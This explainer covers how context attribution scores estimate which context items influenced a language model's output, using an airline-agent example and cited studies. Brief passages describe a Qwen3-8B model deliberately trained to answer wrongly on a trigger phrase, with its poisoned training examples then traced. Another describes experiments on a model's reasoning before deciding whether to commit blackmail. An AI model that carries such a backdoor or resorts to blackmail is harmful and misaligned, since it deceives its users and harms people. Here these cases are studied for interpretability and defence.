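# How reliably attribution scores show which context items influenced a language model's output

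## What an attribution score claims

Context attribution means working out which parts of a language model's input led it to generate a given piece of text. In current systems the input, or *context*, includes the user's messages, documents from a search step, the output of software tools, notes saved in earlier sessions and the model's own previous replies. An attribution method gives each part a score meant to express its influence on the text. Developers use these scores to debug a system, check a doubtful statement, or find the passage an attacker used to steer the output.

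*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer support. In turn 28 of a conversation, an agent (a language model that can call tools and act over many steps) tells a customer that travel insurance will refund a cancelled booking in full. That promise came from turn 24, where the agent concluded that the customer was eligible. It based this conclusion on a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance field in a tool result at turn 9, which it had reached through a series of lookups starting with the user ID the customer typed in turn 3. Yet when Tang and colleagues scored all the earlier turns in a single pass, turn 27 scored highest. That turn comes right before the promise, but it only confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance, so it wouldn't help the airline support or refute the promise if the refund never arrived.

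### The probability of a response

Most attribution scores refer, directly or indirectly, to a probability. A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, write for a context $C$, a query $Q$ and a response $R$ with tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ in essentially this form:

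$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Products of this kind shrink quickly. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero. Researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −139) with a separate term for each token's contribution.

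Logarithms also make comparisons easier to read. If a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the phrase has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of −1.02. When the model scores the same tokens again with one document deleted from the context, the middle probability might fall to 0.05 while the other two stay the same. The phrase's probability would then be 0.036 and its log-probability −3.32. This drop of 2.30 in log-probability means that the phrase has become ten times less likely, whatever its length.

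In this exercise, the model assigns a new probability to the original answer instead of writing a new one. When the phrase of interest is in the middle of a response, the part of the response before it also stays in the input. So if the agent has already written "you are eligible" in the same message, the words about the refund may remain likely even after the evidence for eligibility is removed.

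### Items, spans and scores

A *context item* is a unit of the input that can be scored, such as a sentence, a passage, a document, a memory record or a turn of conversation. The *target span* is the part of the output whose origins someone wants to explain, such as the agent's words about the refund. An *attribution score* is a numerical estimate of a context item's influence on the target span. Sorting the items by score produces a *ranking*.

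Cohen-Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as any function that takes a list of $d$ items and returns $d$ real numbers, each intended to signify importance. This definition is deliberately loose and would admit a function that returned random numbers, so the scores are informative only with a definition of "importance" and a way to check them against it.

The choice of unit affects the ranking. Tang and colleagues score sentences and then give each turn the score of its best sentence, so a long tool result with a single decisive line can outrank a turn in which every line matters a little. Averaging over sentences could reverse the order. The size of many scores also has no fixed meaning, unlike the fall in log-probability in the example above. The attention-based scores in *Tokengeist* typically lie between 0.01 and 0.15, and their scale shifts from one part of a conversation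 to another, so an item that scores 0.12 for one target span did not necessarily matter twice as much as an item that scores 0.06 for another.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

The word "attribution" has long had two meanings, which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) named corroborative and contributive. *Corroborative* attribution identifies sources that support a statement, because they contain the same words, a passage that the statement paraphrases, or facts from which it follows. It compares only the contents of the source and the statement, so the same sources would corroborate the statement whichever model produced it. *Contributive* attribution identifies the sources that caused a particular model's output.

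Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution over training data, comparing the model with a second one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the context, where the comparison takes much less compute because one can delete a document and run the same model again.

Attribution also requires deciding what counts as a change in the output. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" to the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" One measure is how much the model's loss on that answer changes without the source, where loss rises as the probability of the answer falls. Another is whether the model's new answer still states the original fact. By this second measure, the source contributed if the answer becomes "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it becomes "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance.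 The first measure could show a large effect in both cases.

A document can support a sentence without having caused it, most clearly when the model would have written the sentence anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?". A search step supplies a document stating that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites it. The citation is correct, but the model may have answered from *in-weight knowledge*, information learned in training that it can use without finding it in the context, and then attached a document that supported the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this process post-rationalization. In that case the document has full corroborative value and almost no contributive value. The answer is identical either way, so readers can't tell from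 it which process took place. In a cruder form of post-rationalization, the model would cite a document about Berlin's nightlife merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

A document can also influence a statement without supporting it. Suppose the airline's policy covers cancellations for illness only with a doctor's note, but the model omits this condition and writes that everyone who is ill will get a refund. A search for support finds no document that backs the statement. A contributive method should identify the clause that led to the error, which is more useful to whoever has to correct it. Someone deciding whether the airline owes the refund, however, needs the policy itself, not an account of how the model produced the statement.

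### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution score can be wrong about the model it describes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heat-map, which shades each word of an input according to its score, as a testable claim about which parts mattered to the model's decision. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the scores match what the output depended on, and *plausibility* is how convincing they look to a person. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

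An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to human labels of the "right" evidence, which record what a sensible reader would have used. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore measures plausibility by agreement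 with reference sentences and faithfulness by how the output changes when the input is changed.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only with respect to a stated model, family of interventions and tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. The second requirement is harder to meet for conversations. Removing turn 9 from the airline transcript makes the agent appear to quote a record that no one has fetched, and a model may behave oddly on such a text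 for reasons unrelated to the importance of turn 9.

### Records of what came from what

An agent's context fills up with the model's own output. When a message arrives, the model writes either a reply or a *tool call*, which is a structured request such as a booking lookup. Other software executes the request and appends the *tool result* to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Many agents also save text to a memory store, and a later session may load it. An assistant turn is therefore an output when the model writes it and a context item for later outputs, as turn 24 was for the promise in turn 28.

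To track this, a system can store links alongside the text. A *derivation edge* records that one piece of content was produced from another, and a *provenance graph* is the network of these edges from an output back to its original sources. In Tang and colleagues' graphs, the target turn is the root, every edge runs from a later turn to an earlier one, and the paths end at user or system messages, where content entered from outside. Some edges don't need to be estimated. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's tool calls and outputs, with edges that connect a call to what it returned and edges that mark the exact reuse of a value. An edge of the second kind would connect the customer's user ID to a lookup that contained it.

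Such graphs mix different kinds of relation. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, separates *use*, which a system can log as it happens, from *dependence*, which holds only if the outcome would have differed without the item. A log can show that a memory record was in the context, but showing that the record shaped the reply requires rerunning the step without it or inferring the dependence by other means. Neither use nor dependence implies support, because a false memory can drive an action without justifying it. Wang and colleagues also ask that each edge be labelled as logged by the software, inferred by a later analysis or declared by the agent, because these origins deserve different degrees of trust.

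The easiest record to keep would link every output to everything in the context at the time. It would be accurate in a sense, since the model computes each token from all the tokens before it, but nearly useless. In a 30-turn conversation where every second turn is the model's, there would be 225 links, and the refund promise would have the same kind of link to the customer's "hello" as to the insurance field. If one tool result later proved false, every subsequent reply would be suspect, including those that had nothing to do with it. The record would never omit a true source, but the investigator would still have to read the whole transcript. Weights on the links are an attempt to show which links mattered.

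Those weights can come from four kinds of evidence. The first is how far the probability of the target span falls when items are removed from the context and the model is run again. The second comes from inside the model, either from gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in an item, or from attention weights, which govern how much each earlier token feeds into the next prediction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) builds on attention weights because the model computes them anyway. The third is how closely an item's wording or meaning resembles the target span. The fourth is the model's own account of what it used. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), the answer comes with a line meant to name the outside information the model relied on.

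## Deciding what counts as influence before computing a score

Two attribution methods can rank the same context items differently even if both are accurate, because they may measure different things. One may estimate how much less likely a reply becomes without a document, while the other estimates whether the reply would still be correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call this *specification mismatch* and distinguish it from *approximation error*, in which a method estimates the right quantity badly. More computation can reduce approximation error, but it can't remove a mismatch, because the two quantities differ even when computed exactly.

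Li and colleagues studied the influence of training examples, not context items. Their framework specifies influence in three parts: the behaviour to measure, the change made to a training example, and the training process that turns this change into a different model. For context items, the evaluator reruns the same model on an altered input. The evaluator still has to choose the unit of context, the target span, whether to use the original response or a new one, the measure, and what replaces a removed item. An item's "true influence" is undefined without all of these choices.

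### The unit and the target span

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly score sentences, though their definition also allows words, paragraphs and documents. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large units, then split a few selected sentences into phrases or words, which limits the number of model runs on long inputs.

When the context repeats information, the ranking can depend on whether sentences or whole turns are scored. Suppose the tool result in the airline conversation gives the customer's insurance status once in a field and again in a summary line. Deleting either line leaves the other in place, so the log-probability of the refund promise falls by only 0.1. Deleting the customer's one-sentence account of her illness lowers it by 1.0, so that sentence ranks first among sentences. But deleting the whole tool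 result removes both copies of the insurance status and lowers the log-probability by 3.0, so the tool result ranks first among turns. Giving each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence would not correct this, because both insurance lines score low.

If the units are very small, deleting one can reverse a sentence's meaning. Deleting "not" from "illness is not covered without a doctor's note" gives "illness is covered without a doctor's note". The score then measures the effect of stating a false policy, which may be much larger than the effect of leaving the policy out.

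The target span can be any unbroken run of tokens in the response, and the choice of span can change how the context items rank. In the reply "Your booking is cancelled, and your insurance will refund the fare in full", the turn that confirms the cancellation may have the most influence on the whole sentence but almost none on "the fare in full".

Li and colleagues found that the best attribution target for detecting corrupted training examples depended on how the examples were corrupted. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B further on 5,000 science questions with explanations, after giving 500 of them a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation taken from a different question. They then tested how well four attribution methods ranked the corrupted examples, using a measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.10. For wrong answers, the methods scored 0.64 to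 0.94 when the target was the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the explanation. The pattern reversed for mismatched explanations, where one gradient-based method scored 0.596 with the explanation as the target and 0.242 with the answer. The methods also did poorly at finding wrong answers when the target was the full response, probably because averaging over many tokens dilutes the effect on the one token that gives the answer.

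### Rescoring the response or generating a new one

After altering the context, one can either recompute the probability of the original response or have the model write a new response and compare the two texts. The first method requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The second requires only text, but a model that samples its words can give different replies to the same context, so it takes several replies to separate an item's effect from chance. If the model instead always picks the most likely word, the comparison misses any effect too small to change which word that is. For example, a word whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still appears.

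Suppose an instruction at the start of the airline conversation asks for informal language. Without it, the agent would write "The insurer will reimburse the entire fare" instead of "You'll get a full refund". The promise is the same, but the log-probability of the original wording falls by perhaps 4.0. Removing the policy document lowers the probability of "full" from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises that of "partial" to 0.5. The log-probability falls by only 0.81, but the new reply promises less money. Rescoring the original reply therefore ranks the style instruction above the policy document, while comparing the replies' meanings reverses that order.

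Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these approaches on news summaries from DistilBart, a model with 306 million parameters, and on answers from Flan-T5-Large, with 770 million. Rankings based on log-probability clearly differed from those based on comparing texts. Different text comparisons also produced different rankings, with a rank correlation between two of them of 0.75 on the summaries and 0.83 on the answers. On the DistilBart summaries, they also removed the top-ranked text and measured the effect in three ways. The log-probability rankings did well on all three measures, so they recommend log-probability where it is available.

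Eighty-eight machine-learning practitioners also looked at highlighted articles and judged a text-comparison method more faithful than the log-probability method. They saw only the highlights, not what happened when the highlighted text was removed, so their preference is evidence of plausibility. Both models are also much smaller than those behind current assistants, for which the size of the disagreement may differ.

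### The measure

Once the original response is fixed, a score can use its probability in several forms. A raw difference in probability treats a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 like a fall from 0.11 to 0.01. A difference in log-probability depends on the ratio, so it treats the second fall as much larger. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the *logit-scaled* probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the logarithm of the odds, because they fit a linear model to the results, and a linear model suits an unbounded quantity better than one confined between 0 and 1.

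The table gives three invented removals, each affecting a different phrase in the airline agent's reply.

| Item removed | Target span | Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance field | "in full" | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 2.40 |
| Policy page | "within seven working days" | 0.02, 0.001 | 0.019 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
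| First mention of the user ID | the ID, repeated in the reply | 0.999, 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 4.71 |

By probability, the insurance field mattered far more to its span than the policy page did to its own. By log-probability, the order reverses, because the insurance field's span became half as likely and the policy page's span became twenty times less likely. By log-odds, the user ID ranks first, because the odds of repeating it correctly fell from 999:1 to 9:1. All three calculations are correct, but the conflict between them matters when a system compares scores across spans or adds up an item's scores over the sentences of a reply.

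For a single span, these three measures always rank the removals of single items in the same order. Li and colleagues prove the equivalent result for training examples, showing that two measures give the same ranking for a given target if one always rises when the other does. The guarantee requires comparing every removal with the same starting point. It doesn't hold for methods such as Shapley values, which average an item's effect over many partly emptied contexts and so combine falls from different starting points, such as 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.1.

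Measuring influence by whether the answer is correct can give different results from measuring it by the right answer's log-probability, because correctness also depends on the probabilities of the other options. Suppose a model gives the right option in a four-option question a probability of 0.90. Removing document A lowers this to 0.40 and leaves each of the other options at 0.20, so the model still answers correctly. Removing document B lowers it only to 0.45 but raises one wrong option to 0.50, so the model answers incorrectly. A therefore has more influence than B when measured by log-probability, but only B has any when measured by correctness.

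Li and colleagues measured how much such choices reorder a ranking when there is no approximation error. They used a simple classifier of clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, for which they could compute influence exactly. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 test images, changed one part of the specification at a time, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ. This is the share of image pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

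Ranking by loss and ranking by the log-odds of the right class gave τ = 1.000, as the proof requires. Loss and the margin over the strongest wrong class gave 0.747. Loss and the model's raw score for the right class, before it is converted to a probability, gave 0.408, so the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. They agreed better at the top, sharing 79% of their highest-scoring 5%. The raw score leaves out what happens to the competing classes. For a small neural network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, τ with loss was 0.944 for the margin and 0.501 for the raw score.

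Other parts of the specification also mattered. Ranking training images by the effect of removing them and by the effect of increasing their weight gave τ between 0.771 and 0.980 on Fashion-MNIST, depending on the size of the increase, and close to zero on CIFAR-10. The lowest τ on Fashion-MNIST, 0.043, came from a different comparison, between the effect of one training step and an estimate of the effect of training to completion. Context attribution involves no training, so that comparison has no counterpart there. None of these correlations predicts how much two rankings of documents would differ, but they show that different specifications can produce different rankings even when the scores are calculated exactly.

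The choice of measure also affected results in a language model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular setting, then searched for the responsible training examples. One method scored 0.872 when it used the raw score of the answer and 0.481 when it used the loss on the full response. Retraining without the tenth of the training set that ranked highest by the answer's raw score cut the rate of triggered wrong answers from 80.9% to 5.3%. No measure was best for every method and task, so the choice has to depend on the question someone wants to answer.

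### What takes the place of a removed item

Cohen-Wang and colleagues exclude an item by deleting its tokens, and they note that they could have used a placeholder instead. Researchers can also mask the item, which keeps its position but prevents the model from reading it, or replace it with neutral text of similar length or a plausible alternative with different content.

In the airline conversation, deleting the insurance field might lower the log-probability of the refund promise by only 0.4, because later turns still imply that the customer has insurance. Changing the field to "insurance: none" might lower it by 5.0. Deleting the customer's illness might lower it by 1.2, and replacing the illness with a reason such as "I changed my mind" might lower it by 2.0. The illness then ranks first under deletion, while the insurance ranks first under substitution. Deletion tests whether the reply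 depended on the item, given the rest of the context and what the model learned in training. Substitution tests whether the reply changes with the item's content, and it can reveal an effect even when the model had already learned the original fact in training.

A placeholder also differs from a deletion. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested 14 language models on finding information left out of long inputs and reports that marking the omissions improved performance by 35.7% on average. A model may therefore respond as usual after an unmarked deletion but react to the note "document removed", for instance by warning the customer that it lacks information. The warning would lower the probability of the original reply whatever the document contained.

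The clearest evidence that the choice of replacement changes how attribution methods rank comes from vision. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50, an image classifier, with over 2,000 images. They used the Deletion test, which replaces the pixels a method scored highest and measures how quickly the classifier's output falls. They ran it with 11 replacements, including black pixels, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed markedly with the replacement, both on ResNet50 and on a second kind of classifier.

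Picard and colleagues also prove that the way inputs are changed can reverse their ranking even in a linear model, whose workings are fully visible. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose two inputs have values 1 and 5 and weights 2 and 1. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the value, which is 2 for the first input and 5 for the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output on average by half the weight, which is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Picard and colleagues treat this reversal as a defect of the test, but it also fits specification mismatch, because setting a value to zero measures its contribution while adding noise measures sensitivity to a change.

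These results rank methods rather than context items, and a document, unlike part of an image, can simply be left out. But in both text and images, a realistic replacement can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in a removed patch of background, it paints more snow. A language model asked to fill a gap in a conversation could likewise write the missing fact back in from the surrounding turns.

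### Contexts unlike the training data

A language model learns from text in which replies usually follow from what came before. Deleting one document from a list of ten leaves an ordinary input, but deleting turn 9 from the airline transcript does not, because the agent then quotes a record that no one fetched. If every deletion made the context equally strange, the ranking would be unaffected, but later turns depend on some items more than others. A tool call could score high because deleting it makes the context incoherent, even if its content had no bearing on the reply.

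In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this distortion *missingness bias*. In one example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas, although the tumour remains visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model chooses each answer on altered and on intact inputs. This detects a drift towards one answer but would miss errors that cancel out across a dataset.

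Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Across text, images and tables, other replacements, including deleting the words, reduced the bias inconsistently. The bias also varied with the share of the input removed, so it may distort scores differently for methods that remove half the context at a time than for methods that remove one item. They reduced the bias with a linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that answers on altered inputs match those on intact ones. The correction suits questions with a few fixed answers better than free text, because it can overfit when the possible outputs include every token in the model's vocabulary.

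The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has two parts, *agreement* and *validity*. Agreement limits the error of the scores' predictions to a tolerance $\xi$. If the scores imply a change of $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ in the model's raw score for an output token, and running the altered input gives a change of $\Delta\ell$, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi.$$

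Validity, the requirement that training covered such altered inputs, guards against measuring how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar ones.

A score obtained by deleting an item and measuring the result automatically agrees with that deletion, so validity is the only condition in doubt. Steerling-8B, the model built to satisfy the definition, learned to reconstruct text with anything from none to all of its tokens masked, so a masked token is a normal input for it. Most deployed models had no such training, and a user can't add it by choosing a better attribution method.

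Unfamiliar input can also make an effect look smaller than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes experiments that replaced sentences in a model's written reasoning before it decided whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, had effects close to zero because the model often ignored them or quickly overrode them. Replacements that the same model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

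A natural replacement may still say the same thing as the original. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), regenerating a sentence that carried out a calculation usually produced another sentence of the same type, while regenerating a statement of a plan more often produced a different type. *Thought Anchors* therefore adds a measure that counts only replacements with a different meaning. Both studies concern sentences the model wrote itself. A retrieved document or a customer's message comes from outside the model, so someone has to decide what a realistic alternative would have been.

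### What a published score should state

Anyone who publishes an attribution score should state:

- the model and version, with the settings used to generate text;
- the unit scored and the rule for dividing the context into units;
- the exact target span, and which earlier parts of the response stayed in the input;
- whether the score comes from rescoring the original response or from new responses, and how many;
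- the measure, including whether it adds or averages over tokens;
- the exact replacement for a removed item, and how many items were missing at once;
- any evidence that the model behaves normally on contexts altered in this way.

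## Estimating influence by removing context items

Deleting a context item and running the model again is the most direct test of its influence, but the result depends on what else is in the context. If one document repeats another, deleting it has no effect while the other is present, but the output may depend on it once the other is gone. Removal methods differ mainly in which other items they leave in place, so they can give the same item very different scores even when the model, target span and measure stay the same.

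### One example and three sets of scores

Suppose an airline's agent promises a customer a full refund, with four items in its context. Documents A and B both state the refund policy. C gives the booking date, which determines whether the policy applies. D is an irrelevant notice about baggage. The output measure is the log-probability of the promise, minus its value when all four items are absent. It is 6 when the context contains C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. A value of 6 means that the promise is about 400 times as likely as it would be without the four items. For a set $S$ of items,

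$$v(S)=\begin{cases}6 & \text{if } C\in S \text{ and } (A\in S \text{ or } B\in S)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An item's *leave-one-out score* is how much $v$ falls when only that item is removed. Removing A leaves B and C, so $v$ stays at 6 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. Removing C reduces $v$ to 0, so C scores 6. D scores 0.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To compute it, we add the items to an empty context one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in $v$. An item's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. D never changes $v$, so only the order of the other three items matters.

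| Order of arrival | Item that raises $v$ from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C receives the 6 in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4. A and B receive it in one order each, so their values are each 1.

A *surrogate model* is a simple formula fitted to predict the measure based on which items are present. The simplest kind is linear and consists of a constant plus a weight for each item present. If we fit it by least squares to all 16 subsets of the four items, counting every subset equally, each item's weight is the average of $v$ over the eight subsets that contain it minus the average over the eight that don't.

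Four of the eight subsets with A also contain C, so their average is 3. Only two of the eight subsets without A contain both B and C, so their average is 1.5. A's weight is therefore 1.5, and so is B's. Six of the eight subsets with C contain A or B, which gives an average of 4.5, while every subset without C has a value of 0. C's weight is 4.5 and D's is 0. The constant works out at −1.5, so the fitted formula is

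$$\hat v = -1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 4.5c + 0d,$$

where $a$ is 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, and likewise for the others.

| Item | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | Surrogate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (refund policy) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B (refund policy) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C (booking date) | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| D (baggage notice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the full context, the surrogate correctly predicts 6. If A and B are both missing, it predicts −1.5 + 4.5 = 3, but the true value is 0 because the agent no longer has the policy. The surrogate makes this error even though it explains 73% of the variation in $v$ across the 16 subsets. The other scores also underestimate the effect of removing both items. The leave-one-out scores of A and B sum to 0 and their Shapley values sum to 2, but $v$ actually falls by 6.

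No choice of weights can make a sum of one number per item correct for every removal. Removing A alone or B alone has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 6. The sum would have to assign 0 to each item and still total 6.

### Removing one item at a time

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out score of item $s_i$ for a response $R$, a query $Q$ and a context $C$ as

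$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q),$$

where $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the context without that item. The score answers the question "What if this item alone were gone?" It suits someone who is thinking of deleting one document, or who wants to know whether a single wrong record changed a reply. By definition, it also finds the single item whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

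An item can score 0 even if the model used it. In the example, the agent may have copied its wording from A, but A still scores 0 because B can replace it. Leave-one-out scores can also count the same effect twice when items work only in combination. If B were not in the context, A and C would each score 6, since the promise depends on both. Their scores would total 12, although the whole context has an effect of only 6. The sum of leave-one-out scores can therefore fall below or exceed the total effect of the context.

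For $n$ items, the method needs one run on the full context and $n$ more, each with one item missing. Each run rescores an existing response, which takes much less compute than generating a new one. But the total compute grows roughly with the square of the context's length, because a context with twice as many items needs twice as many runs and each run processes twice as much text.

### Shortcuts for leave-one-out scores

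AttriBoT combines several ways to reduce this computation. Liu and colleagues tested them on three question-answering datasets with about 1,000 examples each. The *target model*, the one whose leave-one-out scores they wanted, was mainly Llama 3.1 70B, and they repeated some of the tests with Qwen 2.5 72B.

A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the tenth sentence doesn't affect its calculations for the first nine. *Caching* stores those calculations so they can be reused. This halves the work in theory, but it made scoring only about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores differed only by small rounding errors.

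*Hierarchical search* scores large units first. For a context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, scoring every sentence directly takes 50 runs on nearly the full text. The hierarchical method first removes each paragraph in turn, which takes ten runs, and keeps only the two highest-scoring paragraphs. It then scores their ten sentences within this shortened context, which takes ten more runs on a fifth of the text. By Liu and colleagues' formula, this reduces compute by a factor of about 4.5. The method works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

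This assumption fails when the context contains duplicates. If A and B are in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph lowers $v$ by 6, while the scores of its sentences add up to 0. If they are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph alone has no effect, so the search may discard both. If the search keeps A's paragraph but drops B's, A scores 6 in the shortened context, although its exact leave-one-out score in the full context is 0. The high correlation on HotpotQA suggests that such cases were uncommon there. They may be more common in agent transcripts, where tool results and replies often repeat earlier facts.

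A smaller *proxy model* can compute the scores in place of the large one, by measuring how likely the large model's answer is with and without each item. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B, agreed somewhat less with the large model. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard items unlikely to have influenced the answer, then scores the rest with the large one. When the 8B model kept just ten sentences, they included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores from the 70B model.

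Combining the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster than the exact calculation, and attributing a response then took about one-thirtieth as long as generating it. On HotpotQA, the faster scores' agreement with the sentences that human annotators had marked as important was 10% lower than that of the exact scores. A proxy can match the human labels and still miss a quirk of the target model, and agreement with the large model's own leave-one-out scores did fall by more than 10%. The 10% figure therefore understates the error.

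TracLLM, a system for attributing responses to very long contexts, divides the context into large groups, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits those in half, and repeats until each group holds a single passage. With 1,024 passages, eight groups per round and four kept each time, it would need eight rounds and 64 group scores, compared with 1,024 scores for scoring each passage separately.

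The result depends on how the search scores a group. If it scores a group by removing it from the context, it can discard A and B in the first round, as above. If it scores a group by testing it without the rest of the context, A and B no longer mask each other's influence, but joint dependence becomes a problem. In the example, neither the policy nor the booking date has any value alone, so groups that contain only one of them score 0.

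### A guarantee for leave-one-out scores

None of these shortcuts has a proven limit on its error. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a limit under an assumption about the model. It also proves the minimum number of model evaluations that any method of the same kind would need.

They first allow items to be partly present. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is 0 when the item is fully present and 1 when it is deleted. Values in between reduce the attention that the model can pay to the item's tokens. The output measure then becomes a smooth function $\phi(w)$, which has a Taylor expansion around the full context:

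$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} a_{ijk} w_i w_j w_k + \cdots$$

The first sum contains the effect of slightly fading each item. Later sums contain the curvature of that effect and the interactions between items. Without the later sums, a single gradient calculation would give every leave-one-out score exactly. These higher-degree terms make the problem hard because there are $n^2$ coefficients of degree two, $n^3$ of degree three, and so on.

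*Stability* is the assumption that these terms shrink quickly. Let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the overall size of the coefficients of degree $r$, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A function is stable if, for every positive number $B$ and every degree $r \ge 1$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\alpha(B)$ does not depend on the degree. The guarantee uses $B = 4$, for which the bound becomes four times smaller with each degree. Distant terms then contribute so little that the algorithm can ignore them.

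Liaw and colleagues estimate the remaining terms through random *sketches*. A sketch changes all the weights in a random direction and computes how the gradient responds, including its higher derivatives. Each sketch gives a little information about every item. Averaging several sketches, after discarding the most extreme values, gives an estimate for each item and indicates how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then deletes the items with the most uncertain estimates one at a time and measures their effects exactly.

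For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with a fixed probability of success such as 99%, the number of evaluations is of the order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

or $n$, if that is smaller. Leaving out constant factors, this is about 15 for an error of 0.1 and about 215 for an error of 0.01. The number does not increase with the length of the context. Stability limits the sum of the squared higher-order effects over all items, so only a few items can have large ones, however many there are.

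Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching *lower bound*. In the worst case, any algorithm that receives the same information from each evaluation (the value, the gradient and the gradient's derivatives along a chosen direction) needs at least this order of evaluations. Their proof uses functions with only second-degree terms, whose coefficients are random. For these functions, estimating the leave-one-out values amounts to estimating the diagonal of a random matrix from its products with a limited number of vectors. The bound doesn't rule out faster methods for models with more structure, such as those whose replies always depend on just two or three items.

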